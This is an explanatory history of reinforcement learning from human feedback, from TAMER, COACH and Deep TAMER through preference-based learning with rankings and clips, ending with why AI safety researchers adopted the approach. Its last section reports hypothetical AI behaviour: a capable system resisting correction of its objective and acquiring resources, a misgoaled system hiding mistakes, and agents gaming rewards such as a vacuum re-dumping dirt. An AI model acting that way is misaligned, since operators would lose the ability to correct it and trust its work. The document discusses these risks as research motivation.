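Trainers also use rewards in ways the algorithms weren't designed for. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked people to train a simulated robot with rewards and punishments. They found that people rewarded past actions, as intended, but also gave rewards in advance to guide what the robot did next.

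Suppose the robot has just turned away from the oven and now faces a bowl. The trainer gives it a reward to encourage it to pick up the bowl. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm credits the reward to the turn the robot just made, so the robot becomes more likely to turn away from ovens.

Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that it could take guidance as well as feedback, and in a second study its learning improved significantly on several measures. *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, reported that trainers also changed their methods as they formed an idea of how the learner worked. Designers of learning algorithms therefore cannot assume that a trainer will give the same signal for the same behaviour throughout.

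### TAMER, step by step

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone designed an algorithm around the way people give feedback. They introduced it in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", and extended it to faster tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). They wanted a method for tasks that the trainer could not perform. Flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert, for example, but a person who can't fly one may still be able to tell whether it is flying well.

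The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. If the trainer presses nothing, the algorithm learns nothing from that moment, because the trainer may be looking elsewhere or may have been satisfied and left.

**Credit for delayed reactions.** In the video game Tetris the agent placed less than one piece per second, so it was clear which placement the trainer meant. Knox and Stone's other task was mountain car, in which a car sits in a valley between two steep hills. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was reacting to one action between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that interval equally likely. Each action gets a share of the credit equal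 to the probability that the trainer meant it. For a key press that comes just as a step ends, the shares are:

| When the action took place | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the key press | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.375 |

**The model of the trainer.** The algorithm uses a formula to predict the trainer's feedback for any action in any situation. In both experiments the formula was a weighted sum of features. For Tetris, these were changes in 22 numbers describing the board, such as the height of each column and the number of covered holes. Each time the trainer presses a key, the algorithm compares the feedback with its prediction and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Suppose it had predicted 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the three credited actions above, from the most recent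 to the oldest. Its combined prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2. If the trainer's key press counts as 1, the error is 0.8, and the weights shift so the formula predicts more approval for similar actions.

At each step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval, without adding up predicted approval over the future as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Knox and Stone's reason is that the trainer has already thought about the future. A trainer watching Tetris disapproves as soon as a piece covers a hole, though the damage may only show many pieces later. An ordinary learner would have to discover that connection from the score.

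The greedy choice also keeps the agent from circling to collect reward, as the bicycle did in 1998. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note that programs which treat human feedback as an ordinary reward often fall into such loops. If a trainer praises the bicycle for approaching the goal and says nothing when it retreats, a learner that adds up future praise will circle so that it can approach again and again. A greedy learner compares only the praise for its next move, so it keeps approaching until it reaches the goal.

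Knox and Stone found that the trainer's feedback leads even a greedy learner to try new actions. Each time the trainer disapproves of an action, the predicted approval for that action drops, until another action looks better and the agent tries it. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are good, but it would fail where the best action is one the trainer has never thought of.

### Tetris and mountain car

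Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. The agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. Published programs that learned from the score were much slower to start, but three of the four listed here went much further:

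| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed for its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better. Scores several thousand times higher were possible in Tetris, though perhaps not with this agent. Knox and Stone suspect that the limit came from how the algorithm updated its formula, or from the formula itself, which may have been too simple to capture what the trainers wanted.

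In mountain car, 19 people each trained three agents for 20 attempts apiece, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa, a standard algorithm, which learned from a penalty of 1 point per time step. One version was tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. The human-trained agents beat the version tuned for 3 attempts throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 for the first five attempts, and after that the two were about equal. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both versions, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

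If anything, the comparison gave Sarsa an advantage, because Knox and Stone tuned its settings through fifty or more rounds of trials that are not counted among its 20 attempts.

The objectives in both tasks, lines cleared and time to the hilltop, are easy to write down. Knox and Stone chose tasks with a known reward so that they could measure the results. The experiments showed that, on tasks where a written reward also worked, a person's approval could replace it and save a lot of practice. Knox, Setapen and Stone returned to the second task in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, whose title has "with" where the modern name for the field has "from".

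### Praise depends on what the trainer expects

TAMER's model predicts one level of approval for each action in each situation. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they chose a learning method that could adapt to changing feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues later tested whether trainers' standards change.

The researchers hired people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ran from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats. The researchers had scripted the dog's every step, so it was not learning from the feedback. For the first two rounds, depending on the trainer's group, the dog took a bad route across the green squares, an alright route that went the long way round, or the best route. In the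 third round, the dog took the alright route for every group, and the researchers looked at the feedback for its first step.

That step was identical in all three groups. Trainers gave it a median of +24 if their dog had been bad, −23.5 if it had been alright, and −18 if it had been good. The first group differed from each of the other two by a statistically significant amount.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage. This is the return expected after taking a particular action, minus the return expected if the agent carries on as usual:

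advantage = (expected return after this action) − (expected return under the current policy)

Suppose the bad route is worth 0 points, the alright route 6 and the best route 10. Starting along the alright route then has an advantage of +6 for the bad dog and −4 for the good one, which matches the signs of the feedback. For the dog that always takes the alright route, the advantage is 0, yet trainers mostly punished it. They were apparently comparing its route with the one they wanted as well as the one they were used to. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that feedback depends on the current policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

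Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does not use a model of the trainer. A reward makes the recent action more likely, a punishment makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. The fading praise that lowered Cobot's average reward does no harm here, because once the agent does the right thing every time, the advantage of doing it again is zero and the trainer can stop.

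MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. A trainer with a games controller taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the two. With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that the trainer had built up from parts. When going back and forth, it drifted off course on the way to the ball because it had partly forgotten that step while learning about the cylinder. For the other behaviour, the trainer used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach at once, but TAMER cannot spread a reward over so many actions.

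They traced the forgetting to TAMER's model with a simple test. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay, using many rapid rewards that the algorithm added together, and then taught it to move forward. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once for staying. With made-up numbers, the model might have predicted 5 points of approval for staying and 3 for moving. A single reward of 1 point was less than the predicted 5, so it lowered the prediction for staying to below 3, and the robot moved.

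This is a convincing account of a real flaw, but the evidence that COACH works better in practice is weaker. The only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who used training methods that COACH was designed to exploit, and the paper describes the results without giving scores. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three. Other researchers had already combined COACH with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019).

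### Fifteen minutes of bowling

By 2017 deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, could learn Atari games from the pixels on the screen. TAMER's formula was too simple to handle pixels. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a deep network and tested it on the game Bowling. Before collecting any human feedback, they trained part of the network to compress two screen images from 51,200 numbers to 100. They also stored every piece of feedback and trained the network on it repeatedly, so that it could learn more from each key press.

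Nine trainers each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents beat the trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine trainers finished with an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful when nine trainers worked with it for the same length of time.

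Other deep reinforcement learning systems had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 at Bowling after days of training on the game's own score. Deep TAMER beat them, and it also beat the previous best method, which learned from human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback is a better choice than demonstrations when a task is hard to perform but easy to criticise.

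Bowling was a favourable case, however, because the game offers only four actions and few decisions matter for each ball: where to stand, when to release it and whether to spin it. The result also arrives within seconds. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before pressing a key, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The agents did worse when the researchers credited feedback to a shorter interval. The researchers tested no other game because large numbers of human trainers are hard to find.

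### Nobody can watch it all

TAMER and its deep version learn quickly because the trainer judges each action. This does not work for the Hopper, because a viewer can see that it fell over or hops awkwardly but cannot tell which of the last few hundred torque settings caused the problem. The learner has to discover the movement through its own practice, with a reward at every step, and deep reinforcement learning needs a great deal of practice.

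Warnell and colleagues compared their system with others that normally train for 50 to 100 million steps. At the bowling study's 20 steps per second, that is about 700 to 1,400 hours of play. A trainer watching eight hours a day would need between 87 and 174 days to train one agent on one game. At the bowling trainers' rate of one signal every 25 steps, this trainer would press a key 2 to 4 million times, whereas most of the Tetris trainers had stopped after five games.

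## Ranking a robot's attempts, 2011 to 2016

If a person can't watch all of a robot's practice, the robot could practise alone for hours and then show them one finished attempt. The person would only have to judge whether it was better than the best one so far. It is hard to decide what the robot should aim for when it practises alone, because it then has no reward to guide it.

In 2011, two groups at the same conference presented methods for learning from comparisons. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an expert rank whole attempts, and they intended the method for swarms of robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) compared individual actions, and their most striking example came from cancer treatment. Neither paper cites the other. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth,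 Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists at least one earlier system, built by Zucker and colleagues in 2010, which learned from comparisons between situations.

### What one robot in a swarm should do

A swarm is a large group of small robots that do a job together. Suppose an engineer wants fifty of them to search a building. Good searching is easy to recognise from above, because the robots spread out across the rooms. But to write a reward for a single robot, the engineer would have to know what that robot should do when its left sensor detects something five centimetres away. The object might be a wall or another robot, and the right response depends on what the other forty-nine are doing. Akrour and colleagues compare this to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony achieves a given task.

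The engineer can't demonstrate the robot's part either. They could steer one robot by remote control, but they would first need to know its part in the search. The sequel, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), explains that the expert has a goal for the swarm as a whole, so nobody knows the reward for an individual robot.

Simulation offered little help. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots. Real robots also differ slightly from one another because of manufacturing tolerances, so a simulator predicts their behaviour poorly. Akrour and colleagues therefore wanted a method that could run on the robots themselves and required little from the expert. They assumed only that the robots could make an attempt and that the expert could tell a better attempt from a worse one. They aimed to have the expert look at between a few dozen and a couple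 of hundred attempts.

### From a ranking to a score

Preference-Based Policy Learning repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks the attempt against the earlier ones.
3. The algorithm fits a scoring formula that agrees with the ranking.
4. The robot practises alone, using the formula as its objective, and picks the next policy to demonstrate.

The formula needs a description of each attempt. Abbeel and Ng had given their highway learner features such as the car's lane, but a swarm robot has no measure of its position or its distance from its target. It has only a log of its sensor and motor readings at each moment. Akrour and colleagues grouped similar moments together. A moment started a new group if it differed from every existing group by more than a set amount in at least one reading. They then described each attempt by the fraction of time the robot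 had spent in each group, without anyone having to say what the groups meant.

The score of an attempt is a weighted sum of these fractions. If μᵢ (mu) is the list of fractions for attempt i and w is the list of weights, the score is w · μᵢ, which means multiplying each fraction by its weight and adding up the results. For every pair in which the expert ranked attempt i above attempt j, the weights should satisfy:

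w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ, with ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Among all the weights that do so, the algorithm chooses those that make this quantity as small as possible:

½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (sum of all the ξᵢⱼ)

The better attempt must outscore the worse one by a margin of at least 1, because otherwise the algorithm could set every weight to zero and score every pair as a tie. The expert's ranking can't always be matched exactly, so the ξ (xi) terms let a pair fall short of the margin with a penalty, and C sets the size of that penalty. This technique, a ranking support vector machine, already existed for other ranking problems.

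A small invented example has just three groups of moments and two attempts, and the expert prefers attempt B:

| What the robot's log shows | Attempt A | Attempt B | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall ahead, turning on the spot | 60% | 20% | −1.25 |
| Wall to the left, moving forward | 10% | 50% | +1.25 |
| Nothing in range, moving forward | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Score | −0.625 | +0.375 | |

These are the smallest weights that give B its full margin of 1. If the robot later tries a policy that spends 10% of its time facing walls, 70% following them and 20% in the open, the formula gives that policy a score of 0.75, which is better than B's. The robot can calculate this score from its log without further human input.

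To find such policies, the robot uses an evolutionary search. It makes random changes to its current policy, tries out the variants, keeps the best and repeats. The score alone would make the search too conservative, because a group of moments that the expert has never seen has a weight of zero and so adds nothing to the score. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for visiting different groups from those in earlier demonstrations. The bonus grew after a demonstration that improved on the previous one and shrank after one that didn't.

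The weights also change as the robot improves. Following a wall may distinguish better attempts from worse ones early on, then get no weight once every attempt does it. So the score is more like a record of what has distinguished good attempts from bad ones so far than a fixed reward.

### A maze and a pair of robots

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated robot with eight infrared sensors and two motor controls. The sensors had a range of 6 centimetres, so they gave the same readings everywhere far from a wall. The robot's policy was a neural network with 121 weights.

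In the maze, the robot had 2,000 steps to reach a target zone on the other side. A simulated judge preferred the attempt that got closer to the target or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was small. The robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average. A similar evolutionary search without a scoring formula showed the judge every policy it tried and needed 140. The formula filtered out unpromising policies before the judge saw them.

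In the other main test, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The simulated judge counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close together. The task was difficult because most policies make the robots wander and seldom bring them together, and because the sensors could barely distinguish the other robot from an obstacle. The method needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as the search without a formula. The results for both tests are averages over 41 runs.

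The score's usefulness depended heavily on how each attempt was described. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the score to the 121 network weights instead of the robot's log, they gained nothing over showing the judge everything. A tiny change in one weight can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right, which makes the whole attempt look different.

The second test used only two robots, which is too few for a swarm, and it also weakens part of the motive for the method. A reward for collective behaviour was easy to write down in this case, as the number of tiles the robots explore together. But someone has to measure that number from outside, since neither robot knows which tile it is on. The method turned judgements about the pair into a formula that each robot could compute from its own sensors, and an engineer would have struggled to write that formula.

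The robot also did far more work than the judge. In the maze, it tried 70 policies between one demonstration and the next, for a total of roughly 2,600 practice runs before it reached the target. That many runs are easy to do in a simulator, but the method was meant for cases without a good one, where somebody would have to charge the batteries and put the robot back at the start.

### Sixty points for a death

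Cheng and colleagues turned to comparisons because of a different problem. An earlier team had used reinforcement learning to choose chemotherapy doses for simulated patients, and had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. That number was arbitrary, as were others in the reward function, which needed four thresholds and eight scores. The team had noticed that these values strongly influenced the results.

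Cheng and colleagues replaced the numbers with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

- If the patient survives one and dies under the other, survival is better.
- If the patient dies under both, neither is better.
- If the patient survives both, one is better only if it is at least as good on two measures, the worst toxicity during treatment and the size of the tumour at the end, and actually better on one.

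Under this rule, many pairs have no winner. One treatment may leave a smaller tumour while the other poisons the patient less, and the rule provides no way to weigh one benefit against the other. A numerical reward makes every pair comparable, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Their algorithm ranks the actions available in each situation. It tries each dose several times on a simulated patient, following the current policy afterwards, and records each pair in which one dose does significantly better than the other. It then trains a small model for each pair of doses to predict which is better for a given patient, and combines the predictions by voting. The older method they built on recorded a result only when one action beat all the others. That seldom happens with 17 similar actions, but these form 136 pairs, many of which may have a clear winner. In tests on balancing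 a pole and on mountain car, where a weak car must be rocked out of a valley, the older method succeeded less often as the number of actions grew, while the new method's success rate hardly changed.

On 200 new simulated patients, no random mixture of fixed doses could beat the learned dosing policy on both toxicity and tumour size. A longer version of the work, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), adds that fewer patients died under the policy than under any fixed dose or random dosing. The policy still has to prescribe some dose every month, so it also trades tumour size against toxicity, but at an exchange rate nobody chose. It isn't obvious that a doctor would prefer that to an arbitrary rate written down where people can argue about it.

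In these experiments, a program applied the rule to simulated outcomes, and no doctor or other person judged anything. A person would find the program's task hard. Wirth and colleagues point out in their survey that someone judging which of two actions is better has to foresee where each will lead, whereas someone comparing finished attempts can see how they turned out. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any situation, which the swarm researchers lacked. Later work mostly asked for comparisons between attempts.

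### Choosing the next question

If the expert's time is scarce, the robot should not ask about attempts that are sure to be bad or that will teach it nothing. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* used its rough bonus for novelty to avoid such attempts. In APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), Akrour and colleagues replaced the bonus and simplified the expert's task to comparing each new attempt only with the best one so far.

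After a handful of answers, many different sets of weights still agree with everything the expert has said. A new attempt may score well under some of them and badly under others. APRIL values an attempt by asking how good the better of the two would be, the new attempt or the current best, on average over all the weights that remain possible:

value of showing x = average over w of max(w · u_x, w · u_best)

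Here u_x and u_best are the descriptions of the new attempt and the current best, again as fractions of time.

Suppose only two sets of weights remain, they are equally likely, and the current best attempt scores 5 under both. A safe new attempt scores 6 under both, so the value of showing it to the expert is 6. A risky one scores 10 under the first set and 1 under the second. Its average score is 5.5, but if the expert rejects it, the robot keeps its current best, which scores 5. The value of showing the risky attempt is therefore the average of 10 and 5, which is 7.5, so APRIL shows that one. The expert's answer also reveals which set of weights is right.

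There are infinitely many possible weights, so APRIL uses two sets to approximate the full range for each candidate. It fits the ranking formula once as if the expert had preferred the new attempt and once as if they had preferred the old one, then gives more influence to the set of weights that fits the earlier answers better.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL, which received only a simulated judge's answers, with inverse reinforcement learning, which received an expert demonstration at the start. On mountain car, the judge preferred the attempt that reached the hilltop sooner or came closer to it. On a version of the cancer task with twelve monthly doses, it preferred the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end, which imposed a fixed trade-off between the two that Cheng and colleagues had avoided. Over 101 runs of each task, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after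 about 15 comparisons on average. Inverse reinforcement learning had found the best policy after 7 rounds of computation on mountain car and 2 on the cancer task, but those rounds required nothing from the expert beyond the original demonstration. A standard evolutionary search did not match inverse reinforcement learning on either task in the time allowed.

Fifteen yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 32,768 possibilities, too few to determine the mountain car policy on their own, since it was a neural network with 37 adjustable weights that could each take any value. The comparisons only had to give a good estimate of how much each group of sensor readings should count, and the robot then learned the policy through its own practice. This worked because the tasks were simple enough for a weighted sum of the fractions of time spent in each group to capture what the judge wanted.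 It would not work for a goal that depends on the order of events, such as putting a cup down before letting go of it, if both orders produce the same mix of readings.

### Short clips and a hidden target

To rank whole attempts, the expert has to watch each one to the end. Akrour and colleagues noticed another drawback, that an expert may like or dislike an attempt because of one fragment. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) instead showed the expert two short clips that began in the same situation and asked which was closer to the behaviour the expert wanted. The common starting point makes the comparison fair. If one clip began with a bicycle upright and the other with it already toppling, the expert's answer would depend more on the starting positions than on the riding.

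Their method has no scoring formula. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tries to work out what it is. The distance between a clip and the target policy is the average difference, added up over the steps, between what happens in the clip and what the target would have done from the same start. The probability that the expert prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then:

P(clip 1 preferred) = Φ((distance of clip 2 − distance of clip 1) / σ)

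Φ (phi) is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability, which rises from 0 to 1, and σ (sigma) sets how often the expert makes mistakes. With σ at 1, as in the experiments, two clips equally far from the target each have a 50% chance of being picked. If clip 1 is closer by 1 unit, the expert picks it 84% of the time, and if it is closer by 2 units, 98% of the time. So in this model, the expert makes mistakes mostly when the clips are at similar distances from the target.

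Each answer makes some policies more likely to be the target and others less likely. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities, and the algorithm represents them by a large sample of plausible policies. Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of using this sample to choose questions:

- **Disagreement.** Pick a starting situation and draw two plausible policies. If they would behave very differently from there, show the expert a clip of each. If not, try another situation. The required difference is large enough that, if one of the two were the target, the expert would recognise it about 95% of the time.
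- **Expected change of belief.** Generate many possible pairs of clips, calculate how much the answer to each would be likely to shift the probabilities, and ask about the pair with the largest expected shift. This takes about ten times as much computation.

Four tests used a simulated judge. In mountain car, the learner learned as much from 50 questions, chosen for how much the answers were expected to change its beliefs, as from more than 500 random ones. Many policies for that car behave almost identically, so random questions tended to show the judge two clips that looked the same. Choosing questions this way also helped a lot in the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

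Choosing the questions helped much less in the other two tests. The acrobot is a two-part robot that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and must swing up into a handstand using only a motor at its hips. Twenty-five answers to random questions were enough to find the target policy, so there was little left to improve. The bicycle test used the simulator that Randløv and Alstrøm built for their 1990s experiments. From most positions the bicycle falls whatever the rider does, and two clips of a bicycle falling look much alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore started the clips close to upright, where good and bad riding are easy to distinguish, and random questions then worked about as well as chosen ones.

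Clips lasted 10 steps in most of these tasks. For the bicycle they lasted 300 steps, which is only a few seconds of riding. Christiano and colleagues also used clips of a few seconds in 2017.

The method had an important advantage in the experiments because the simulated judge had a hand-designed target policy and answered by the same distance rule that the learner assumed. A human judge might have no particular policy in mind, and someone watching a swarm certainly doesn't, which is why they were asked to compare attempts. The rule would also make the judge mark down a robot that found a better way to do the task than the target policy, because the robot would have moved away from the target.

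### Mistakes, ratings and unknown physics

Akrour and Sebag, with two colleagues, later addressed unreliable judges in *Programming by Feedback* (2014). Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single best set, and allows for wrong answers from the judge. Wirth and colleagues report that one version could also improve its policy from previously recorded movements, without new practice for every update. However, it first needed a large collection of recordings, which they consider unrealistic in many cases.

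In a 2014 paper on active reward learning, Daniel and colleagues had the judge rate each attempt with a number. Ratings contain more information than comparisons because they give the gaps between attempts as well as their order. As Wirth and colleagues note, it isn't clear that people can supply that extra information reliably.

By 2016 most methods for robots with continuous movements still needed a model of the robot's physics, either given in advance or learned. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) introduced an algorithm that did not. It estimates a reward for each situation from the comparisons, then improves the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using all the movements the robot has made so far. Each update changes the policy only slightly, so the robot keeps trying different things and the judge has varied attempts to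 compare. The robot made ten attempts per round, and in each round after the first, a simulated judge answered one question.

This was enough to learn the bicycle and acrobot tasks in 25 and 15 rounds. The new algorithm also did better than *Programming by Feedback* on a small grid world that Akrour and colleagues had designed to be hard for such methods. It had no special procedure for choosing questions, and Wirth and colleagues suggest that complicated ones may be unnecessary. Wilson's mountain car result suggests the opposite. The most likely explanation is that choosing questions matters when random behaviour produces similar-looking clips, and that a well-controlled search produces fewer of them.

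The acrobot test showed that comparisons, like written rewards, can fail to guide a robot when none of its attempts succeed. The judge compared how many steps each attempt took to reach the goal, but a robot moving at random seldom reaches it within the 500 steps allowed. If both attempts failed, the judge could not rank them. The researchers avoided this problem by ensuring that every run produced a usable comparison within its first three rounds. A human judge might do better, because a person can often see which of two failed swings came closer to the goal.

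### Who was judging

According to the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, nearly all the tests in this line of work used small standard problems and a program that judged attempts by a known reward. The best methods typically needed between 5 and 40 comparisons to solve these problems. Using simulated judges let Akrour and colleagues repeat an experiment 101 times, because nobody had to sit through it. A known reward also lets researchers measure how well the robot has learned.

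But a simulated judge requires an objective that somebody has already written down. These experiments show that an algorithm can recover a simple objective from a few comparisons, but not that it would recover one nobody knows how to write. A simulated judge also doesn't get bored, as Cobot's users did, or change its standards as the robot improves. Shifting standards should affect comparisons less than praise, since the judge looks at both attempts at the same time, but almost nobody had tested this on people.

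Keeping the number of questions small also depended on a compact description of behaviour. Someone usually had to choose the features, and Wirth and colleagues warn that finding a small, suitable set requires expert knowledge, "if possible at all". Akrour and colleagues avoided that choice by grouping the sensor readings automatically, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the precision of the grouping, which they named as the main limitation of their approach. The number stayed below 1,000 for a robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors, but a camera has thousands of pixels.

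A few projects did use human judgements. Chess annotators have long marked moves and positions in published games with symbols for "good move", "blunder" or "White is better". Wirth and Fürnkranz turned these symbols into comparisons to train a chess program. Their best results required 2.12 million comparisons, even with just 15 hand-chosen features, and only approached the strength of a formula written by experts.

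Kupcsik and colleagues ran the test closest to the original purpose in 2015. They taught a real robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting still or running past. The handover had to be comfortable, and nobody has a formula for that. The person who took the bottle compared the attempts and could also rate them from 1 to 10. Over five trials, the handovers improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates. Combining ratings with comparisons seemed to work better than using either alone. However, the robot had only a few settings to learn, and Wirth and colleagues could not establish how many comparisons people had made or how far the result was from the best possible handover.

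## Why AI safety researchers took up human feedback, 2014 to 2017

Roboticists turned to human judgements because they wanted robots to do things nobody had a formula for, such as handing someone a bottle comfortably. Between 2014 and 2017, AI safety researchers took an interest in the same technique because they were thinking about what AI systems far more capable than any robot of the time would do if their designers got the objective slightly wrong.

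### A small error in a powerful system

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry about giving machines the wrong objective to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. The paper also borrows an example from a standard textbook, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by endlessly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Stuart Russell, who had helped to define inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, co-wrote both the textbook and the 2016 paper.

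Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the most extreme version of the argument famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose a system is not malicious and plans better than people in almost every domain, but its objective leaves out something people care about. The system will sacrifice that thing whenever doing so advances the objective even slightly. It will also tend to acquire money and computing power, which are useful for almost any objective. And it has a reason to stop its operators from correcting the objective, because the correction would make it worse at achieving its current one.

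A robot that maximizes its reward may damage things the reward leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot earned 100 points for delivering the box and lost one point for every second it took, a 20-second path through the vase would earn 80 points and a 22-second path around it would earn 78, so the robot would break the vase. A penalty for breaking the vase would still not cover damage to the electrical sockets or the walls.

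For a very capable system, what the objective leaves out could matter much more than a vase. Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to build huge numbers of robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. Taylor and colleagues think many of the dangers in Bostrom's book would shrink if someone could write down "find a cure without doing anything drastic" as an objective.

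When OpenAI's boat went round in circles, its developers could see what it was doing and switch it off. Bostrom's argument turned a nuisance for roboticists into a safety problem because it concerned a system that people could not switch off in time. In 2014, nobody could test whether such a system would behave as he predicted. Amodei and colleagues were wary of extreme scenarios, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They thought the ordinary risk of accidents in machine learning was reason enough to work on the problem.

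### An agent that seeks approval

Paul Christiano, who was at Berkeley when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, asked in blog posts from 2014 onwards whether a capable agent needed a goal at all. He proposed instead an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

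In chess, an ordinary agent makes the moves that win. An approval-directed agent makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, so it will lose games if the overseer plays badly. Christiano accepted this weakness because he expected the agent's failures to be milder. If the overseer is tired and rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, which the overseer can notice and fix. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has an incentive to hide the mistake. An approval-directed agent would also let people redesign it whenever its overseer approved of the redesign.

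Knox and Stone's TAMER already worked somewhat like Christiano's proposal, since it greedily chose the action with the highest predicted approval. But TAMER's trainers reacted within a second, while Christiano had in mind what a person would conclude after long reflection.

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues used only half of his idea. Human judgements define what the agent should do, as he had proposed, but the agent tries to maximize predicted approval summed over time, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with reward. It therefore still pursues a goal, though one learned from people.

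### Making judgement affordable

Anyone who wanted to train an agent on human judgements had to pay for them. Christiano addressed this cost in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital whose running example is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Developers usually trained such programs on answers written by people. Christiano objected that this method gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. It also pushes the program to answer as a person would, even when it could be clearer in a more mechanical style.

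Christiano preferred to let the program answer and have people rate the result. But the program's answers change as it learns, so people have to keep rating new ones. He suggested training a second program, an evaluator, to predict the ratings, and using its predictions to train the first. Both would learn at the same time.

He also considered having the evaluator compare answers instead of scoring them, because somebody would have to keep adjusting a scoring scale. Standards should rise as the program improves, so an answer that earned 8 out of 10 early on might deserve a 5 later. Finally, he wanted to use people's time on the cases that would teach the evaluator most.

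Apart from the subject matter, this is very close to the 2017 method. It is also close to what Akrour, Wilson and their colleagues had already done with robots. Christiano described the evaluator as a straightforward idea that would be challenging to get working well. He added a new motive. He expected systems that involved people more to be easier to control, and he thought the cost of human feedback was holding back both those systems and research on them.

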